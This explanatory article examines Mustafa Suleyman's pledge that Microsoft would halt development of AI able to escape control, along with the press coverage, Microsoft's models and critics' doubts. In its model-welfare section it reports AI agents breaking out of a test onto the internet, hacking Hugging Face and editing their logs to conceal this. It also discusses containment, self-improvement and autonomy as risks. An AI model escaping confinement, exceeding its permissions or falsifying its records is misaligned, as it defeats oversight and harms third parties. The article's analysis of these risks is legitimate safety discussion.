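# Mustafa Suleyman's December 2025 pledge that Microsoft would stop developing AI that could escape control

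## What did Suleyman say, and where?

In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue developing an AI system that might escape human control until it could prove the system safe. Microsoft AI, a division of Microsoft, built up the Copilot assistant and trains the company's own MAI models. A month earlier Suleyman had set up a team there to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance across all or nearly all tasks. He made a similar point to Axios a year later, saying "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

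Suleyman made the pledge in one sentence, saying that until "we can prove that it will remain safe", Microsoft "won't continue to develop" a system with "the potential to run away from us". He was answering a question about what superintelligence meant to him, and he defined it as a system that could learn any task it encountered and outperform "all humans combined, at all tasks". He said it was "very uncertain" how anyone would contain and align such a system.

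Containment means keeping an AI system secured and under control, whatever it is inclined to do. Alignment means making the system's own aims and conduct accord with human interests. In principle, a developer could achieve one without the other, for example by securely containing a badly aligned system. Suleyman wants both containment and alignment, and he calls the result "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that stays subordinate to people. He had laid out the idea in November 2025 in a Microsoft AI essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*.

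### Suleyman, Microsoft and the OpenAI contract

Suleyman was born in London, dropped out of Oxford at 19 and helped start a helpline for young British Muslims. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it four years later. He left Google in 2022 and co-founded the startup Inflection AI, then joined Microsoft in March 2024 along with a number of Inflection's researchers.

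Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The deal also put a ceiling on the computing that Microsoft could spend on training, which Suleyman described to them as "a big limitation" for such a large company.

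He explained the bargain to Bloomberg in more detail. Under agreements from 2019, OpenAI would build AGI while Microsoft built the chips and data centres and received a licence to OpenAI's models. Later, OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build for it, so it went to other suppliers. In return, Microsoft became free to pursue AGI itself. In a joint statement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", and that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

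One restriction survived. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI reached, a ceiling on computing power would still apply, though the two companies set it far above the systems that then trained the leading models. Microsoft also kept its licence to OpenAI's models, through 2032. (The companies have amended the agreement again since, as Microsoft has announced.)

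Before 28 October 2025, a promise by Microsoft not to build a runaway superintelligence of its own would have added no restriction, because the contract already ruled out the attempt. When Suleyman made the pledge six weeks later, Microsoft was free to try to build superintelligence and was hiring people to do so. The pledge was still about future work, though. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Suleyman expected the new team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level of their time.

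### The wording, in two versions

Suleyman made the pledge on *The Mishal Husain Show*, an interview podcast that the journalist Mishal Husain hosts for Bloomberg, in the episode "Mustafa Suleyman Isn’t Like Everyone Else in Silicon Valley." Judging by the episode's timestamps, he made it between 5:50, when the two turn to defining superintelligence, and 7:35, when Husain asks about the "Wild West" of AI.

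Bloomberg first quoted from the conversation in a news story on Thursday 11 December 2025, which Bloomberg Law carried as *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). It then published an edited text, with Husain's annotations, as a Weekend Interview. Ma (2025), in *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers*, dated the interview to Friday 12 December, but that can only be the day the text came out, since Bloomberg had quoted from the conversation the day before.

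The two versions differ on the most important point, whether the refusal is conditional. In the news story, Suleyman says without qualification that Microsoft won't continue to develop a system that could run away from us. In the Weekend Interview, the same refusal begins with "Until we can prove that it will remain safe". The interview's fuller wording is the better guide to what he meant, because a reporter short of space could easily have cut the condition, while an editor is unlikely to have added it. Bloomberg did tidy the interview, but the evidence for that is a small trim: Suleyman calls his stance "kind of a novel position" in the news story and "a novel position" in the interview.

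Under this condition, Microsoft would stop development but could resume once it had shown that the system would stay safe. This is a much weaker commitment than renouncing superintelligence, which Suleyman had founded a team to build a month earlier.

The opening of the news story has another paraphrase, in which Suleyman "pledged to halt such work if it posed a threat to people". On that reading, the work continues until somebody finds a danger. Under the wording in the Weekend Interview, work on a system that could run away stops until somebody shows it is safe, which is much harder than finding a danger. The full sentence is therefore less final than the flat quotation but more demanding than the paraphrase printed just above it.

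### Developing and releasing

Suleyman made a second, separate promise a little later in the interview. Husain asked whether this meant Microsoft would not release a superintelligence tool until it was confident of controlling it. "Yeah, I think that's right," he said. He called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites — red lines" and said everybody in the industry had to sign up to that.

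Suleyman's pledge was about developing a model, which means training and testing it, rather than releasing it to customers. Months can pass between the two, and the company's own staff may be running the model every day during that time. A system able to escape control could do so before any customer used it. A promise only to hold back release would let Microsoft train an uncontained superintelligence and keep it for internal use, which the pledge about development rules out.

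The standards also differ, since Suleyman said "prove" about development but for release agreed to Husain's word, "confident", which is weaker. He may have meant the red lines to cover both stages, because he never said what containment and alignment were prerequisites for. But he was answering a question about release, so the safest reading is that the red lines apply only to release.

Husain then asked how much confidence anyone could have in such controls. Microsoft had recently disabled some services for Israel's Ministry of Defense after The Guardian reported that they might be used for mass surveillance. According to Husain's note on the exchange, Microsoft had at first said it had no evidence that its products had harmed people or that the Israeli government had broken its terms. Suleyman praised the reporting and said the company had acted as soon as it knew. He conceded, "It is hard,"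 and said the most a company could do was audit its systems and remove customers who broke the rules as quickly as possible. The case bears on the pledge only indirectly, because it involved misuse by a customer rather than a system escaping its makers' control.

### Three capabilities to watch for

What would a system with the potential to run away look like? Suleyman came closest to an answer when Husain asked whether the pledge made his rivals the Wild West. He declined to judge them. He saw no evidence of large-scale harm at that point, and no indication that AI systems were "improving themselves, or operating autonomously". But he named three capabilities that would raise the level of risk:

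- setting their own goals
- improving their own code, the starting point for what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps to build a stronger one
- acting autonomously

He said "we all predict" that these will start to emerge in the next five years, or maybe ten. He gave no basis for the estimate other than this claim of consensus.

Autonomy is the hardest item on the list to pin down. Minutes earlier, Suleyman had described Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that types into a web browser and clicks buttons on the user's behalf, and had told Husain she would very probably be buying her Christmas presents through an autonomous agent within a year. He evidently did not consider this the worrying kind of autonomy. He did not explain why, but the difference may be permission, since he said Copilot Actions always asks before it takes the next step.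 If so, he is distinguishing between an AI that waits for approval and one that does not, and a developer can turn the first into the second by changing a setting.

Suleyman wants companies to proceed cautiously as the three capabilities come nearer, and to accept more transparency, audits and government involvement. He also wants them to make "proactive declarations about how close we are to those three capabilities". The declarations are the most concrete of these proposals, because it is clear whether a company has published one.

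Husain suggested that Suleyman sounded more optimistic than in 2023, when he had called for governance regimes modelled on those for climate change, financial stability and arms control. Suleyman denied having changed his mind. He still wanted a financial stability board for AI, a process like the one for climate, and a body to audit progress. He named the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons as a model for the auditing body, although it is a coalition of campaigners, not an inspectorate. He argued that work on such institutions has to begin now because they take so long to build. But he saw no need for "emergency regulation", and he welcomed the European Union's talks on scaling back parts of its AI Act.

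### What the press made of it

Other outlets quickly picked up the interview, mostly working from the short quotation in the news story, and they rarely included the condition. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* is among the more careful accounts because it ties the "red lines" to releasing superintelligent tools, as the interview does. But it also says Microsoft was coming to the end of an "18 month contract" with OpenAI. The interview mentions no such contract, and the 18 months in it is roughly how long Suleyman had been in his job.

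Other writers used stronger verbs. LatestLY's *Mustafa Suleyman warns against Silicon Valley’s AI rush*, published on 22 December, describes Microsoft as "willing to walk away" from any system that shows signs of becoming uncontrollable. A writer at TelecomTalk described the company as ready to "abandon" such systems. Suleyman used neither expression in the Bloomberg text. Both suggest stopping permanently, whereas he had described stopping until a condition is met.

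The Ukrainian news agency UNN enlarged the speaker and the promise together. The headline of UNN's *Microsoft CEO promises to stop AI work if it threatens humanity* gives him the job of Satya Nadella, who runs the whole company, and turns a halt on one kind of system into a halt on "AI work". (The article under it has his position right.)

Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has warned* departs furthest from the interview. Its full headline says he warned that the odds of existential doom are "nearly absolute", in quotation marks, and adds that Microsoft "could walk away from AI if risks escalate". Suleyman gave no odds of doom in the interview text, and the words "nearly absolute" appear neither there nor in the body of the article. The only figure in the article is in its closing lines, which attribute a 99.999999% probability that AI will end humanity to Roman Yampolskiy,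 an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville.

An earlier Windows Central article, *Will AI end humanity?*, gave Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9%, in connection with his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast. The later article's figure has five more nines, and the headline attributes it to Suleyman instead of Yampolskiy. Suleyman's own remarks to Husain about catastrophe were milder. He said that nobody wants to cause mass harm and that, for all their disagreements, everybody in the industry "is committed to the survival of our species".

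### The restatement of 29 December

Later that month, Suleyman discussed the same three capabilities in harsher terms on the BBC's Today programme. Shehadi's *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* reported the interview in The National on 29 December 2025. Suleyman had told Bloomberg that these capabilities raise the risk and call for caution. On Today, he described systems designed to improve themselves, set their own goals and operate with "complete autonomy", and said that these capabilities "look like we couldn't control it". He said that a system beyond control would not be on humanity's side and that "it's going to overwhelm us".

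On the BBC, he also said more about what a developer would have to prove. He had told Bloomberg only that developers would have to prove the system "will remain safe". He now wanted them to be able to "provably contain and secure and align" whatever they build next, to stop it spreading outside their control, and to keep anyone from hacking or leaking it. The requirement to prevent theft was new, and it means a model could behave well in its developer's hands and still fail the test if an intruder could copy it. He also asked this of "any future development", which covers every company's work, whereas he had told Bloomberg what Microsoft would do.

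## How does the pledge fit the plan for "humanist superintelligence"?

Before making the pledge, Suleyman had described the AI he wanted to build in a Microsoft AI essay of 6 November 2025. His reasoning there explains why he thought Microsoft might need to refuse to build some systems.

Suleyman assumes that a superintelligence will be able to learn how to learn, so it will probably go on improving far beyond human performance. Its makers would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and so would every other company, start-up and government that had one. He wrote that nobody he had met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, had "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee safety, and he invited rebuttals.

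Suleyman thinks developers should still build superintelligence, but of a different kind. His humanist superintelligence stays subordinate to people, works under "real restrictions on autonomy" and tends "towards the domain specific", so that one system might handle medicine and another energy. He expects such systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges", a modest claim that assumes danger comes more from generality and autonomy than from skill within a field. That assumption is plausible for medical diagnosis but much less so for finding security holes in software, a narrow field in which an escaping system would need great skill.

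Suleyman also wants the plan to put people first and speed up innovation, "but in that order", which he explains as "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating". He expressed both aims in interviews that week. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying, "We cannot just accelerate at all costs," and calling that course "a crazy suicide mission". He told Axios, "We are accelerationists." The two remarks are compatible if the order means that safety takes priority whenever it conflicts with speed. The order can hardly mean finishing the safety work before speeding up, because he says containment work never ends.

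On the Silicon Valley Girl podcast later that month, Suleyman called unbounded superintelligence an "anti-goal", something to steer away from. He was blunter in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an opinion piece for Project Syndicate, writing that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence" rather than a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself" (Suleyman, 2025). His position in November was that Microsoft would avoid a runaway system by designing a different one. The December pledge returned to the image of a runaway system, but made it a reason to stop work.

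### The medical example

Suleyman's best example of the plan is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic "orchestrator", meaning software that leads a language model through the steps of a diagnosis. The New England Journal of Medicine regularly prints difficult cases for its readers to solve. According to Microsoft AI, MAI-DxO solved 85% of them, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests. (Two sentences earlier, Suleyman puts even specialists' pass rate in the low single digits, which is hard to square with 20%.)

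Microsoft's researchers released the underlying study in June 2025, having turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the software began with a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate AI model provided each finding only on request. The 20% was an average across 21 practising doctors, so some scored higher. They also worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, restrictions they would not face in a hospital. The study is good evidence that the software reasons well through hard written cases, but only weak evidence of how it would do on a ward, where most patients have common illnesses.

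In December, Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft was putting its diagnostic systems through independent peer review and that clinical trials would follow soon. Six months later, Microsoft announced that it would build a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group. The clinic will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals. Other organisations will get access once the model has been validated.

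A system like MAI-DxO would seldom trigger the pledge, however far it outperforms doctors. People set its goal, which is to name the disease. It does not rewrite its own code, and it only asks questions and requests tests. It therefore has none of the three capabilities that Suleyman told Husain to watch for. A wrong diagnosis could still hurt someone, but hospitals and regulators already have ways to deal with such harm.

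MAI-DxO got its best score running on o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, with the medical part as a layer on top. Restricting a product to medicine doesn't restrict the general model that powers it, and the general model is the part that might one day escape control. In 2025 Microsoft could leave that problem to OpenAI, but it now trains general models of its own.

### Performance "at all tasks"

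If Microsoft built only narrow, closely supervised systems, it would never come near the AI it has pledged to stop developing. The pledge therefore matters only if the plan fails or Microsoft goes beyond it. Suleyman's November essay has no rule for either case. He wrote that Microsoft was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits", and that until somebody could guarantee safety "we need to understand all the avenues facing us". Unlike the pledge, neither statement commits the company to stopping.

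Suleyman's comments are good evidence that Microsoft meant to go beyond narrow systems. In the same interview as the pledge, he told Bloomberg that the company had been a "general-purpose AI development shop" for 18 months. It was no longer bound by its old contract with OpenAI and could now work on methods with "the potential to exceed human performance at all tasks". Five weeks earlier, he had presented humanist superintelligence as the alternative to a system "designed to beat all humans at all tasks".

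These statements would be compatible if Microsoft developed a training method that works for any task but used it only to make specialist systems. But the essay suggests a simpler explanation, that narrowness was never a firm rule. Suleyman wrote only that his systems "tend towards" it, and the first of his three applications is a very general product, an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, work and feel supported. On this reading, human control is the fixed part of the plan and specialisation is a preference. The pledge then matters much more than the essay alone would suggest, because it is the constraint that remains when Microsoft sets that preference aside.

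The pledge requires proof that a system "will remain safe", so the proof has to cover whatever the system later becomes. A month earlier, Suleyman had written that nobody knew how to guarantee this for a system that keeps improving itself. Together, the two statements imply that Microsoft could not at present develop such a system. Suleyman has not drawn that conclusion publicly, and he told Axios in November that Microsoft was pursuing self-improvement.

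### Seven models and a "hill-climbing machine"

Microsoft's first big release under the plan came on 2 June 2026, when Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, announced seven models for reasoning, coding, images, transcription and voice. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a general reasoning model that Suleyman called medium-sized. It has about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses 35 billion of them at a time, according to the technical report's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Microsoft AI builds a “hill-climbing” machine* (2026).

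In optimisation, hill climbing means making a small change, measuring the result, keeping the change if it helped, and repeating. Suleyman called the laboratory itself a hill-climbing machine, meaning "an organization that can continuously improve, cycle after cycle" as it gets more computing power, better data and sharper tests. The abstract also describes a training process with "log-linear" gains, in which each doubling of effort brings roughly the same improvement.

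The thing that improves is a company with people in it, so this is not recursive self-improvement. But Suleyman's definition would still fit if AI systems took over proposing and testing changes. The machine would then amount to an AI improving its own successors, and he did not say how anyone would recognise that Microsoft had reached that point.

According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company trained safety with the same reinforcement learning system as capability, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It counted both helping with a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one as defects. This kind of training makes a model behave better towards customers, but the pledge is about a different problem, which is whether the model would stay under its developer's control.

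In the June announcement, Suleyman called humanist superintelligence Microsoft's "ultimate goal" and said that its systems "must remain tools", answerable to human oversight and subordinate to human goals. He dropped the November definition's preference for particular fields and its explicit limits on autonomy. Specialisation now comes later, when customers tune a general model on their own work, with the Mayo Clinic project as the main exception. The announcement is a weaker statement of the plan than the essay, and it does not restate the pledge, because Suleyman named no circumstances in which Microsoft would stop. He promised "a rapid scale-up in our compute and capabilities" over the next year.

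### Nadella and "deliberate pacing"

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, addressed the question of stopping in September 2026, after several AI researchers had warned that the technology could kill everyone and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed slowing development. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Nadella said Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* quotes him in its headline as saying that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it is helping humanity and under human control.

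Nadella went into more detail in a memo to staff on 14 September. According to IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026), he told them that people should take as much time as the risk requires or lose their licence to operate. He compared pacing to the testing a company does before any release, and he wanted more outside testers.

The next day, on the All-In podcast, he offered something closer to a rule for stopping. He argued that an AI agent that hacks into a system to finish its task has a bug. Engineers who find a bug that makes a database lose data have to stop and fix it, and he argued that an AI laboratory that sees a comparable fault should do the same. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports his remarks at length, including a call for continuous monitoring of what agents do, with records that can stand up to an audit.

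Nadella's support makes the pledge more credible as company policy because he outranks Suleyman, but he supported something weaker. Pacing means going slower, and his rule for bugs applies only after somebody has noticed one, while the pledge requires proof of safety whether or not anything has gone wrong. The difference matters most for a system that, unlike a database, hides its faults. Nadella's remark that uncontrolled AI is "not worth pursuing" sounds as strict as anything Suleyman has said, but it includes no test for deciding when AI is under control.

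That week, Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, and that this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. This develops his December call for companies to declare how close they are to dangerous capabilities. It extends the pledge to the rest of the industry but does not make Microsoft's own commitment stricter.

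### The argument about model welfare

Two days after Microsoft AI published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, Suleyman published *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), which discusses how a rival trains its models. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and that developers must not train them to act as though they were. He writes that controlling something more capable than all of humanity is already an immense challenge, and that controlling something that believes it may be conscious and thinks it has rights "may well be impossible".

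Suleyman is criticising the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude and which it also uses in training. Anthropic writes that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally, and it considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". It does not claim that Claude is conscious, and none of the passages Suleyman quotes on Claude's moral status grants it rights. Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI.

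Suleyman makes three objections:

- The reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a text that treats its moral status as uncertain, so Claude's own expressions of uncertainty are evidence of nothing.
- Claude will imitate the human traits that the constitution encourages, and will seem to have a self and desires that deserve protection. He cites the "retirement interview" that Anthropic held with an older model, Claude Opus 3, before giving it a blog.
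- Consciousness probably depends on biology. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and language models don't.

Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about itself prove little, and Anthropic agrees. In its constitution, it declines to treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence that Claude is conscious. Anthropic is cautious because the science, as Suleyman concedes, "is not settled". Someone who shares Anthropic's uncertainty could also object that training a model to deny any inner life would make it assert something its makers don't know to be true.

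Suleyman's claim about control matters most for the pledge, and the evidence for it is thin. He points to an incident OpenAI described in August. Roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to score as high as they could on a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the live internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. They edited their logs to hide what they had done. "Imagine if they also believed they had feelings and rights," he writes. But by his own account, the agents escaped without any such belief. The incident shows that developers can lose control of AI agents, but not whether talk of consciousness would make that more likely. An experiment could help answer that question by giving otherwise identical models different training about their own nature and comparing how they respond to shutdown or confinement.

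The incident also bears on the pledge because the agents' actions are hard to describe as anything but autonomous, even though people had set their goal. Suleyman had seen no sign of AI acting autonomously in December 2025, but nine months later he was describing agents that could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice".

In December, Suleyman pledged to stop developing a dangerous system. In the essay, he also objects to a way of training AI systems, but he adds no new condition under which Microsoft would stop.

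### "We should stop entirely"

Suleyman again raised the possibility of stopping development in an interview with Ina Fried for *The Axios Show*, published on 1 December 2026. "If we can't align it, we should not build it," he said, as quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). In that case, he added, "we should stop entirely", because he sees the point of the work as making people's lives better.

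At about the same time, Amodei considered a halt or pause "infeasible", but was convinced that developers had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The two men's positions are closer than the quotations suggest, since Suleyman wants to stop only if alignment fails. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman had agreed days earlier with Amodei's complaint that rival chief executives were speaking in slogans.

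Both news reports take Suleyman's "we" to mean AI companies in general, which makes the Axios statement wider than the pledge. It also sounds more final, because "stop entirely" has no "until". But it is a weaker commitment, because he was saying what "we should" do, whereas a year earlier, in December 2025, he had said what Microsoft "won't" do. The burden of proof may also have shifted. Under "if we can't align it", a developer that doesn't yet know whether it can align a system could keep building, whereas under the pledge it would have to stop until it had proof. The quoted words also mention only alignment and leave out containment, which Suleyman had called a red line in December and had put ahead of alignment in the November essay.

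He also expects the question to become practical soon. At a Fortune conference in December 2026, he predicted that AI models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*).

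## Why did outsiders doubt it?

The critics who examined Suleyman's plans most closely tended to believe he was sincere, but they doubted that Microsoft would let him follow through. Much of this criticism was a response to his November 2025 essay, a month before the pledge, but it applies more strongly to the pledge because the pledge is stricter.

### Pressure to justify the spending

In a note on the interview, Bloomberg said the humanist approach might come up against "commercial imperatives", citing an unnamed industry watcher. The note links to *Microsoft’s “Humanist” AI vs. Elon Musk’s “Inevitable” AI*, a Marketing AI Institute article on the views of the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer.

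Roetzer liked Suleyman's position better than any other he had heard on AI development. "I want to believe it," he said. But he expected it to clash eventually with what Microsoft must do to justify its investment in AI. The company has a fiduciary duty to its shareholders, and it might come under immense pressure to give up its position if Meta, OpenAI and Google sold unbounded superintelligence.

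The legal part of this argument is weak, because American courts give directors wide latitude over strategy. A board could easily defend refusing to build something that might escape its control. The commercial part is stronger. Semafor reported that by June 2026 Microsoft's shares had fallen 16% since the start of the year, as investors worried that competitors were taking business from it and that Copilot had too few users.

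When Husain asked whether he was trying to set Microsoft apart, Suleyman replied that the company's business depends on caution. He said Microsoft is 50 years old and 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index use it for email, operating systems and everyday software. "We've got that reputation because the company's been careful," he said. Albergotti had made a similar case in November 2025, arguing that unpredictable AI is a business problem as well as a safety problem, and that Microsoft's customers would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability".

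Microsoft has since taken a slower route at least once because customers might value it. Suleyman refuses to let his teams "distill" other companies' models, which means training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. In his June 2026 keynote, he presented this as a selling point because customers get a model trained on properly licensed data (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026).

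This reply works for products that fail in ways customers notice, but the pledge concerns systems that may work very well, that customers may badly want, and that nobody can prove will stay under control. A reputation for care gives Microsoft little commercial reason to stop developing one, at least until something goes wrong, so Roetzer's objection still applies to the pledge. Albergotti saw the difficulty too, writing that the unpredictability of the most advanced models is part of what makes them powerful. Suleyman told him that people would have to give up some capability to stay in control, and called this "a very tough tradeoff".

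### Was the position new?

A columnist excerpted in Briefly's *Is Microsoft's 'Humanist Superintelligence' vision more than an empty slogan?* found it "difficult not to be cynical" about the announcement and complained that technology companies' slogans tend to be "old wine in new bottles". Suleyman, by contrast, told Bloomberg that he thought his position was novel in the industry. Marketing AI Institute had already called his essay "arguably the first time" a major laboratory had publicly said it was willing to brake to keep humans in control.

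On the history, the sceptic is right. By December 2025 three rivals had published conditions for halting:

- Anthropic had promised since 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards that the policy required.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, told the company to halt development of a model that reached a "critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. Self-improvement was one of the dangers it tracked.
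- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, provided for putting deployment or further development on hold if a model came close to a dangerous ability before the safeguards were ready. A revision in September 2025 gave more attention to models that might resist correction or shutdown.

Microsoft's own Frontier Governance Framework, its policy for testing its most capable models, also provided for a pause.

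Suleyman could fairly call the burden of proof new. Under the rivals' policies, developers keep working until tests suggest that a model has reached a named ability, and must then put suitable safeguards in place. The pledge requires proof even without such a test result. That makes it stricter but also vaguer, since the rivals named the abilities they would test for.

Suleyman's pledge looked stronger by comparison after February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This made an unconditional promise by one company to stop rarer than it had been when Suleyman made his.

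### Promising to stop from behind

Another reason for doubt is that Microsoft was not the leader in AI. A leading company that stopped at the frontier would give up its lead, so the same promise required less sacrifice from Microsoft.

In November 2025, Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team culture focused on "the absolute frontier", and admitted that it would take several years to get fully onto that path. The following June, he told Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with the best models of a few months earlier. He rejected the view that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were too far ahead, saying that Microsoft had the resources "to make sure that we do catch up".

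The test results he gave in the Microsoft AI keynote that week fit this estimate. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of software engineering, which he said put it alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released that model in February, so on this one test Microsoft was about four months behind. He also told the audience that Microsoft's commitment was to keep developers "building at the absolute frontier". (As Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models, it could keep that promise without leading the field itself.)

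Six months later, at the Fortune conference in December 2026, Suleyman described a similar gap as a choice. He said Microsoft was "deliberately" staying two or perhaps three months behind the leading models, because he thought that keeping level with them cost too much. Lichtenberg reports the remark in a passage on safety, directly after Suleyman's comment that safety, alignment and containment are "the only thing that matters". But the reason Suleyman gave was cost, and he may have meant money, since he had told Semafor in June that Microsoft could be the cheapest supplier at the frontier.

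The word "deliberately" is hard to take at face value. In June Microsoft was spending heavily to close the gap. By December the gap had become a policy, although it had shrunk by only a month or two. Suleyman may have changed his mind after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that summer. He may also have been presenting Microsoft's failure to catch up as a choice.

Staying behind could still be a form of caution, whatever the motive. The leaders encounter each new danger first, so a company two months behind can study what happened before it trains a comparable system. It also puts less pressure on the leaders to hurry than a company level with them would. But two months is very little time to understand a failure and design a remedy, and a system that can escape is no safer because another company built one first.

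The pledge had required little sacrifice from Microsoft by the end of 2026 because the company was behind the leading AI developers. If AI becomes able to escape control at some level of capability, Microsoft would reach that level a few months after the leaders and would then have to stop while they carried on. Its position behind them doesn't show whether it would keep the pledge later.

Because of its licence to OpenAI's models, Microsoft could halt its own work and still have advanced models to sell, an advantage most laboratories lack. Suleyman called the arrangement "a best-of-both environment". It makes a halt more believable, because Microsoft could better afford one, but also less useful, because Microsoft's customers might move to a model that OpenAI had continued to develop.

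### "We should accelerate"

Suleyman's support for faster AI development is also in tension with his promise to stop. In November 2025, Goldman and Kahn asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wanted faster development and less regulation. "David's totally right, we should accelerate," Suleyman said, calling it critical for America and the West. He then added that developers should go as fast as possible "within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us".

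With the limit included, there is no contradiction, because a company can want to develop AI quickly and still intend to stop if the AI could escape control. Suleyman's statements about recursive self-improvement are a harder problem, because he told Husain that it is one of three capabilities that would raise the level of risk.

Suleyman made his clearest statement on recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the interview with Axios that same week. He called the question of when and how to let AI systems learn on their own "a difficult one to manage". He said RSI would lead to better performance and that Microsoft was working on it: "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should."

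Yet in Project Syndicate that month, Suleyman rejected any system that improves without end, and in December he saw no sign of AI improving itself. Microsoft was therefore trying to build self-improving AI, which its AI chief considered a warning sign and which, as far as he knew, did not yet exist.

Suleyman may have had two different versions of AI self-improvement in mind. In the mild version, AI writes code or proposes experiments for the next model, and people check the results and decide what to keep. In the extreme version, the process runs by itself with no obvious end. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, reported that Suleyman discussed the extreme version in a June 2026 interview, calling it the singularity. He found the idea of endless, autonomous improvement too detached from reality and close to science fiction.

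That distinction would let Microsoft pursue the mild version while refusing the extreme one. But it offers little reassurance, because a laboratory can move gradually from one to the other by checking a little less each time. And if Suleyman regards the extreme version as science fiction, he is unlikely to look for it in his own laboratory.

By November 2026 Suleyman sounded more worried. Abhijith (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, reported that he had called AI improving AI a dangerous capability, and complained that Microsoft "hasn't hit the brakes" as it puts AI agents on Windows 11 computers. This complaint conflates two issues, because an agent that operates someone's PC may be a nuisance or a security risk but does not train its successor. Microsoft's own research programme is a stronger reason for doubt, and the statement to Axios that the company was pursuing self-improvement is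 still the most direct evidence.

### Stopping alone

Suleyman raised the last objection himself. He wrote in the Microsoft AI essay that there is "at present a collective action problem", because developers of less safe superintelligence might be able to move faster and operate more freely. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on. He thought overcoming it would take "meaningful coordination across companies and governments and beyond".

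If Microsoft stopped and its rivals did not, the world would still face a runaway system from another company. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its own promise to pause. The best reply is that a company is responsible for what it builds, and that each developer that stops leaves one fewer place where containment can fail. A halt by a company of Microsoft's size might also make it easier for governments to demand the same of others. But that depends on how other people react, and Suleyman, in his own essay, treats a single company's openness as only a start.

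Suleyman returned to the subject of coordination in September 2026, in a week when much of the industry was discussing it. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei had published his plan for slowing down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at a joint effort among laboratories. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories should disclose their models' capabilities to outsiders.

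Amodei had gone further, promising independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic, much like that of employees. Suleyman said that laboratories had floated this idea for years, but that somebody would have to find a neutral third party, define what embedded evaluation means in practice, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. These were reasonable concerns, though Anthropic had decided not to wait until all of them were resolved. Suleyman also declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any coming safety pact, which weakened his call for everyone to coordinate now.

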